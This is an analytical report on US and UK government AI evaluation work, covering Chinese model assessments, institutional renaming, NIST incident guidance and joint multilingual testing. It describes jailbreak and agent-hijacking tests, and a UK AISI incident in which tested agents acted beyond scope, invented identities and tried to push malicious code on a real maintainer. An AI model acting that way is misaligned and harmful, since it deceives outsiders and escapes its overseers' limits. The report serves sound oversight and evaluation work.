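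The comparison with American models also doesn't show how much help attackers can actually get from each model, which matters to defenders. The institutes switched off the filters on the closed American models, but ordinary customers get those models with the filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The American models' lead over Kimi K3 may therefore be smaller for attackers than it was in the tests, and Kimi K3 could even be more useful to them.

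### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI's other reports on Chinese models ask different questions, which makes their headline results hard to compare.

| Models and date of report | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption | Behind the American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Capability and cost | About eight months behind in capability, but often cheaper |
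| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Capability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards | Similar to an American model about six months older overall, and about four months older in cyber |
| GLM-5.3 (September 2026) | Cyber capability | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The 2025 report had the widest scope. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

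CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

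One American model was 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. By May 2026, however, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on price and performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The V4 Pro report is most useful for showing how results depend on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months older, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, with 90% against 96% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 97% against 100% on a mathematics test. The gaps were much larger on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate software into other programming languages (44% against 78%),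 and on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%).

Part of the explanation may be that answers to public questions end up in training data, or that developers focus on famous benchmarks. Public tests on which every model scores above 90% also leave little room for a gap. But PortBench may require skills that DeepSeek trained less. The eight-month figure combines all of these results on the item-response scale, with five subjects weighted equally. A company that wants only mathematics could reasonably care much less about the gap.

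CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows most fully how safeguards fail. CAISI gave the model 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when testers used the best of 30 published tricks. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without stating any harmful intent, and it refused none of them. A developer that tested only clearly malicious requests would have thought the safeguards were much stronger.

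The model resisted hijacking well. None of the public attacks succeeded, and it withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the American models. Users can still remove its refusals entirely by altering the downloaded parameters, so CAISI presents the safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that the set-up worked. Outsiders can check the report more easily because anyone with enough computers can download the same parameters and repeat the public tests. CAISI's ExploitBench scores for the closed models are harder to repeat because it tested versions without the filters that customers get.

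UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 from its own tests. It found the model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

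According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai itself reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was less than half of GLM-5.3's. Z.ai may have used different settings, so the difference between the two scores isn't an exact measure of the improvement, but settings alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase in two months.

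### Why the named models are Chinese

All four reports in the table, and the Kimi K3 test, are about Chinese models. An agency with a duty to promote American AI is publishing the weaknesses of foreign products, while most of its findings on American ones stay private. Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, made this easier to criticize when the first DeepSeek report came out, by declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

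NIST answers that the president's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. This explains the choice of models but doesn't show that it is fair. A better defence is that people who download an open-weight model need a public warning, because they run their own copies, which the developer can't fix. The developer of an unreleased American model, by contrast, can fix a flaw before anyone is exposed to it.

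Critics may also suspect CAISI of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. That rules out picking tests afterwards, though a set chosen in advance can still favour one side. The results are more reassuring because some favour the Chinese models. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was often cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. UK AISI's separate tests also support CAISI's main finding on GLM-5.2.

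The scores therefore seem credible. The stronger objection is that CAISI hasn't published a full report on any recent American model. It does include American models for comparison, so readers learn how well they hack and, in some reports, how well their safeguards hold. UK AISI relies on voluntary access and still published separate evaluations of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, so voluntary access evidently doesn't rule out such work.

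### Agents that went beyond the test

Testing powerful models without their filters can put outsiders at risk. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a system running a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the agents being tested had taken harmful action against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

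UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, the institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

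Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That isn't a general rate of misbehaviour. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. However, UK AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

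UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, both common practice in frontier testing. It had not specifically instructed the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off parts of the internet. General security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards, because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation as it ran. The institute admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough.

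It is still unclear whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Some may have believed, at least part of the time, that it was all an exercise. What they believed matters for judging the model's intentions, but the maintainer faced the same malicious code either way.

The disclosure came from the government institute, which described its own mistakes at length and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That makes it hard to believe this was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, as some commentators suspected, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

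UK AISI responded by building tighter network controls, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that every task has a permitted solution. Staff must now justify internet access each time. The NIST centre's earlier plan to limit agents to approved websites, meant mainly to prevent cheating, would also have made this kind of incident much less likely.

The institute has also started to look for this behaviour deliberately. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simulations let researchers study the behaviour without exposing a real maintainer to it.

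### Guidance on incidents during testing

NIST had begun work on AI incidents before UK AISI's incident. At a workshop on 14 May, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management* (2026). One covered attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, and the other covered harm caused by the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. UK AISI's incident would fit awkwardly into either category, since nobody had attacked the models and the institute found no real-world harm.

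The guidance that followed in October fits it much better. The NIST centre, by then called CAISSI, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with two security agencies, NSA and CISA. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. Harm to outsiders isn't necessary. The policies can be implicit, so deceiving strangers can still count as an incident even if the evaluator never told the agent not to do it.

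The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs. If someone hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, as CAISI did in its tests of DeepSeek, the guidance treats the resulting actions as instructed. It also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Evaluators who record near-misses can find weaknesses in their controls before an agent causes harm.

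NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several address problems that UK AISI had described:

- Tell agents clearly what the task includes and what is off limits.
- Restrict internet access to an approved list where possible, and route it through a monitored gateway.
- Use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, and limit communication between agents.
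- Build a way to stop an agent quickly.
- Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up frequently.

The last of these affects how an evaluator has to plan. A tester of ordinary software can usually leave a small mistake in the test environment without much danger, because the software won't look for it. The paper recommends that evaluators assume an agent will look for one, and that they have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

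*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes its practices as especially relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Developers supply such models to the NIST centre under its agreements, so the advice applies to the centre's own laboratory as much as to the companies. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly after an incident, but they are voluntary.

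More than 400 people attended the May workshop, and NIST published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists next steps that include updating the agency's general guide on cybersecurity incidents and working on how to collect evidence and share information. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The British case involved another party, a government institute that was running two companies' models with their filters off when the agents contacted strangers.

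## Evaluation work through changes of name and mandate

The NIST centre has had three names in about three years, and the British institute that tested Kimi K3 with it has had two. Both kept testing models for much the same dangers. The stated purpose of the tests changed more, and in the United States it no longer covers most harms outside national security.

### The new names

| Date | Old name | New name | Stated reason |
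|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | To concentrate on crime and threats to national security |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI | To support innovation and stop limiting innovators |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (NIST) | NIST AI Consortium | To focus on innovation and adoption |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI | CAISSI | To follow a presidential order replacing the term "AI" |

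Britain was the first to drop "safety" from its institute's name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not deal with freedom of speech or bias, although at its launch in November 2023 the government had promised to examine everything from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work wouldn't change. His claim was more believable for the staff who tested models for cyber and biological risks than for anyone who had hoped to study bias.

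The American change came on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint doesn't fit US AISI well, because it tested models by voluntary agreement and had no power to regulate or censor. Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, found the statement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

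US AISI also had a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups, set up in February 2024 to help with its guidance. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new research agreement. In it, NIST no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills it wanted from them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The group became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. According to NIST, it has six task groups on measurement science and evaluation, so its subject has changed less than its stated purpose. The international network of government institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name.

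Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the latest change of name to July 2025, when President Trump said at the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan that he couldn't stand the word "artificial". Trump announced "super intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 and signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a week later. The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities.

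Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that, under the order, "SI" has the same legal definition as "AI" and old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Federal agencies therefore had to rename the technology but not change how they tested it, and the centre's existing agreements with developers are probably exempt.

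The new term is a problem for a standards agency, though. The agreed international term, in SC 42's vocabulary standard, is "artificial intelligence", and many researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A foreign engineer who sees NIST's guidance on incidents in "super intelligence training" could easily think it doesn't apply to the coding agent in the office. The order binds only the executive branch, so private experts in American delegations can keep using the old term. Federal employees in the same delegation may have to use the new one, as American diplomats already do.

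### The mandate, task by task

US AISI never had a statute of its own. Its tasks came from the Biden administration's announcements and a 2023 executive order. Its later tasks, under the name CAISI, come from the Department of Commerce statement of June 2025 and NIST's current description of the center.

| Task | US AISI | CAISI and CAISSI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 | Still a task, and extended to more companies in 2026 | Stayed |
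| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, as examples of "demonstrable risks" | Stayed |
| Guidance and voluntary standards | On safety and security | On security | Stayed, with a narrower subject |
| Work with security agencies | Through the TRAINS Taskforce from November 2024 | Joint methods and tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies | Stayed |
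| Assessment of foreign AI | Not a main task | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Foreign regulation | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | Guarding against "burdensome" rules for American technology | Added |
| International standards | Cooperation on shared methods | US "dominance" | Added |
| Wider social harms | Guidance on detecting and labelling AI-generated content, among other things | Not mentioned | Dropped |

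The CAISI and CAISSI lists share a column because they contain the same six tasks in almost the same words. Apart from replacing "AI" with "SI", NIST made one noticeable edit. The 2025 list names the agency's Information Technology Laboratory as the centre's partner in standards work, while the 2026 list refers only to "NIST staff". This may only be a change of wording.

The word "demonstrable" limited the centre's work less than it could have. A tester can demonstrate that a model writes a working attack, but it is much harder to demonstrate that future agents might escape human control, and a strict reading would have kept the centre away from the subject. By the time the centre published its guidance on control incidents in October 2026, the risk was demonstrable, because UK AISI had reported such an incident in its own tests two months earlier.

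The centre's six tasks also still cover one form of misleading political content. The task of looking for "malign foreign influence" includes tests such as CAISI's count of Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers. A similar count of false political claims by an American chatbot would not clearly fall under any of the six tasks.

Removing the wider social harms from the mandate affected testing less than the table might suggest. When US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, they examined biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software development and the strength of the safeguards, but not discrimination. Testing was already mostly about security before the centre's name and mandate changed, and the new mandate mainly ended plans for guidance on other subjects.

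### The risk management framework

The same politics affected NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework. The agency published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with its own categories and subcategories.

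In July 2025 the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework. The draft keeps the framework's four functions.

That alone says little about how much has changed, because the functions are general enough to hold almost any risk. The instruction affects the subcategories, as the example of a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications shows:

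| Function | What the bank would do | Passages in version 1.0 that the instruction could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may approve the system and who answers for it | Govern 3.1, which asks for decisions by a diverse team, including in its demographics |
| Map | Describe the system's purpose and whom it could harm | Map 1.2, which asks for demographic diversity among the people who establish the context |
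| Measure | Test the system and track its errors | Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias, and 2.12 on environmental impact |
| Manage | Decide which problems to fix and when to switch the system off | None that is as direct |

Misinformation comes up mainly in a companion document on generative AI from 2024.

The subcategory on fairness matters most. An editor could delete the demographic wording about teams and keep the fairness test, in which the bank compares error rates between groups of applicants. The bank needs those figures anyway, because American law forbids discrimination in lending. But companies often refer to the framework in contracts and internal policies. If version 2.0 has no fairness test, a buyer that requires its suppliers to "follow the current NIST framework" will stop requiring one, perhaps without noticing. The environmental subcategory is more likely to be removed, because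 it has less legal backing and the instruction explicitly mentions climate change.

Companies had expected a modest revision. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for corporate risk teams published in March, predicted that the functions and subcategories would stay the same in substance. NIST's choice of 2.0 instead of 1.1 may point to larger changes, although a version number is weak evidence of that.

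### Budget and legislation

Congress set aside up to $10 million for US AISI in fiscal 2024. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the same ceiling for CAISI in fiscal 2026. Funding continued under a new administration but didn't grow, although the centre's work had expanded to include Chinese models, more American developers and a series of guidance documents. Britain, by comparison, put £100 million into its institute's predecessor in 2023.

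The main attempt to give the centre a legal basis is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. The 16 June draft, the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, with $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. "Security" would replace "Standards" in the name, though the draft keeps the old name in the bill's entry for the table of contents.

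The bill's list of duties differs from the administration's. It includes developer agreements, security tests and comparisons with foreign models, and adds nuclear and radiological threats to the chemical and biological ones. The standards work includes robustness and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The bill does not require the centre to oppose foreign regulation or ensure American dominance in standards. The centre could exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. A foreign laboratory would probably find this version of the centre easier to work with.

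The bill would give the centre no regulatory powers, and the arrangement would expire after five years. The commerce secretary could also study whether to move the centre out of NIST.

Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher amount. Even the larger sum would only be an authorised limit, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

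The limit on staff may matter as much as the limit on money. The bill lets the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. Their salaries would total at most about $4.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the $20 million, so the centre could run out of special appointments long before it ran out of money. It also has to compete for these people with AI companies that can pay several times as much. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and withdrew that amendment too.

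After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In late November 2026 the centre was still publishing as CAISSI, with the task list from June 2025, so the bill had evidently not taken effect. Obernolte has also included the centre in a larger draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would override many state AI laws. That might get the centre through Congress faster, but it could also tie a measure that nobody on the committee opposed to one that many states will fight. Until some version passes, a commerce secretary can rename the centre again or close it without needing Congress to repeal a law.

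### Why the testing continued

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had given US AISI much of its work. The institute carried on because it belonged to NIST, which has its own budget and legal authority to sign research agreements. NIST (2025) confirmed in June that the renamed centre would remain part of the agency.

Being part of an established agency made the institute easier to keep, but that can't be the whole explanation. NIST was itself unsettled, since the same notice lists acting heads for its communications laboratory, its Standards Coordination Office, and its legal and finance departments. NIST could also have housed the guidance on AI-generated content as easily as the cyber tests, but the centre's mandate kept only the tests.

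Whether the staff stayed is harder to establish. Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's first director, left in February 2025. Comparing the names on the centre's technical reports from before and after June 2025 would show how many of the testers stayed. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic carried over after renegotiation. They were valuable because the companies and the government had already worked out how to give outsiders access to an unreleased model, and a new office would have had to start again.

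The usefulness of the methods better explains why the evaluation work continued. In January 2025 US AISI published tests of agent hijacking, which NIST still lists among CAISI's work. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Eight months later, CAISI reported its hijacking tests of agents built on DeepSeek's models. The AI safety research on an American product and the security warning about a Chinese one required the same testing skills.

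An intelligence agency has no such second use for a test of whether hiring software treats men and women equally. This difference helps explain why some evaluation work survived and which work did.

In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and other organisations asked Congress to make US AISI permanent. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credits support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public for the continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that helped to organise the 2024 appeal, so this is partly a claim about the group's own success. The unanimous committee vote a year after the change of name is better evidence.

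Each of these supporters gets something from the centre. Security agencies get test results on models that they might otherwise have trouble obtaining. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, has an agreement with the centre for help evaluating AI during procurement. Companies get expert testing at little legal risk. Under the House bill, the centre would have to consult developers before publishing any guidance, and federal, state and local governments could not regulate an activity using information about it that a company had shared with the centre. Industry support on those terms is a reason to expect the centre to last, but also to doubt that it will ever demand much of the companies.

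### Whether the work survived or shrank

In MacKenzie's view, the institute's core mission continued under a new name. A month after the June 2025 announcement, Carvao described the change as a pivot in the vision of AI governance, from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

The record so far supports MacKenzie on testing. CAISI continued to evaluate models, signed up more developers and kept working with UK AISI. It is harder to show that the new name made this possible. The best evidence would be testimony from officials involved in the decision on whether Lutnick had seriously considered closing the institute. Without that evidence, it remains possible that the work survived because security agencies wanted it, in which case it might have survived under the old name too.

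Carvao's reading fits the guidance better. In January 2025 US AISI issued a second draft of advice to developers on managing the risk of people misusing their models. It covered decisions such as whether a model was safe enough to release. NIST's list of the centre's output includes this draft but no final version. The documents CAISI published afterwards deal with benchmarks, statistics and monitoring, and they help developers measure a danger more than decide what to do about it. The October 2026 guidance on incidents is a partial exception, because it recommends specific controls for testing and training.

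Britain's institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. In July 2025, five months after the change, it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers also helped run experiments, with almost 77,000 participants, on political persuasion by chatbots. Neither subject is limited to crime or weapons. A new name therefore doesn't have to narrow the work much if the institute has enough money and its government doesn't interpret "security" too strictly. The American centre has a smaller budget and a more detailed list of tasks.

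Some of the dropped work may also return elsewhere in NIST. The House science committee approved another bill on the same day as Obernolte's, which would direct NIST to support research and standards for determining the origin of digital content. US AISI was doing similar work on AI-generated content before 2025. If NIST's laboratories take over such subjects, the centre's scope will have narrowed more than NIST's.

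Figures on staff time and spending by subject, from 2024 onwards, would settle much of the disagreement. If the share spent on harms outside security was already close to zero under US AISI, the new mandate mostly described existing practice. If that share fell sharply after June 2025, Carvao is right about more than the guidance. Obernolte's bill would require the commerce secretary to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals, priorities and metrics for judging its work. The first report would cover fiscal 2027, so it would not show what happened in 2025.

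## Joint testing by national AI institutes

When laboratories in different countries test the same model and get different scores, a buyer needs to know whether a mistake, a choice of method or chance caused the difference. A group of national AI institutes has worked on this problem since November 2024, when it first met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST, the US commerce and state departments hosted the meeting. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They signed a mission statement, and the meeting brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, as Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

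In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became Network Coordinator, the closest role the network now has to a chair. The new name suited the joint tests members had already run, which were all meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was safe.

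| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tests | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | Each institute scored its own runs |
| Reported in February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | An AI judge, then members' own language experts |
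| Reported in July 2025 | All members except the US | Four anonymous models | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking tasks | Two AI judges and language experts; automatic scoring for hacking |

### How Singapore's maths score rose by six points

The best-documented disagreement comes from the first exercise, on an easy test called GSM8K, which is a set of school maths word problems. All three institutes gave Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. A program then compared its final answer with the correct one. Llama scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

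GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error is about 0.8 points for Singapore's score and 0.5 for the American one. The 6.5-point gap between them is more than six standard errors, far too large to be chance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had used different limits on the length of the model's output, and their programs extracted the final answer differently.

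Both the rule for matching answers and the limit on response length can cause a model to be marked wrong on a problem it can solve. If the answer is 18, a program that accepts only "18" will reject "she earns $18.00 a day". A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it writes down the answer. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. This added about 83 correct answers, more than 60% of those that Singapore had first counted as mistakes.

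The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The gap is only about two standard errors, so chance may explain it. The UK had also used different worked examples from the other two.

The institutes' results differed even more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The US asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving the instructions, and it scored 82.7. The British result is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what the model can do. Nobody had made an error this time, so the institutes could only report the range and explain the settings.

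The US team also tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages and found that it did best in English. But the team had written its examples of reasoning in English for every language, so part of the gap may have come from the test. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and an AI judge

For the second exercise, members translated or checked prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards, with about 700 prompts per language for most of the languages. Singapore ran all the prompts and used a third model to judge whether the answers were acceptable. Members then checked those judgments in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups.

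*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model's acceptability rate in English was about 14% below the rate in its best language.

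The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, one user asked about DNA testing on a named man's lock of hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test required. The judge approved the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the user.

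These error rates are about as large as the safety gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. Some of the judge's errors may cancel out, but a laboratory that relied on the judge alone couldn't say with confidence how much safer a model was in English than in Japanese.

Human reviewers can also disagree for good reasons, since the same answer could be harmless in one member country and unacceptable in another. Canada's reviewers of the Cantonese answers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test for copyright violation in their country, where the copyright expired in 2016. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

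The UK led a separate set of hacking tests. It ran the 40 tasks of Cybench ten times each in English and Korean, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts ten times. Members had agreed on the prompts and software in advance, which saved time on the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). However, laboratories that share software also share its faults. In the first exercise, Singapore found its problem because the other two teams had done something different.

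### Agents and faulty tasks

The third exercise, timed for a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, tested agents. For the part on data leaks and fraud, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated so that nothing could reach real people. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the agent had a harmless job but came across hidden instructions to send out private data.

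*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. An agent could fail by causing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A single pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, so a more capable agent might score better without being any more careful.

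The small number of tasks also limits comparisons between languages. The 95% interval around a pass rate of 57% extends about 8 points on either side, and Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once.

The AI judges did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. For example, both classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Agents' actions are probably harder to judge than chatbot answers. But the organisers also kept the judges' decisions off the reviewers' main worksheet this time, to avoid influencing the reviewers, so some of the extra disagreement may come from reviewers thinking more independently.

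The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two other models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the office took part. The three institutes used two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, the second of which had 79 tasks. They gave the models ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time.

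The institutes found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, could affect two models very differently. An increase from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average Intercode score by about 39% but hardly changed the other's, possibly because the second model's remaining settings already restricted unlikely words. A standard that prescribed one temperature for every model would therefore make tests look more comparable than they are.

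One model also reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit barely improved its score, because the model mostly repeated itself. More recent models do benefit from larger limits, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. If a standards body had set a fixed limit based on the 2025 result, laboratories would now be underestimating new models.

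Some of the tasks were faulty. One Intercode prompt listed the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed for that reason. In another task, the agents couldn't download a file they needed, and both models failed every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A better agent might have found a way around many of these problems, so not all of the failures were false. But if three laboratories run the same faulty task, their scores can match exactly and still be too low.

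### What the network has published

The members turned these lessons into general principles in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- state their objective before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match the settings to the objective
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
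- describe each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that non-specialists can understand
- give the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

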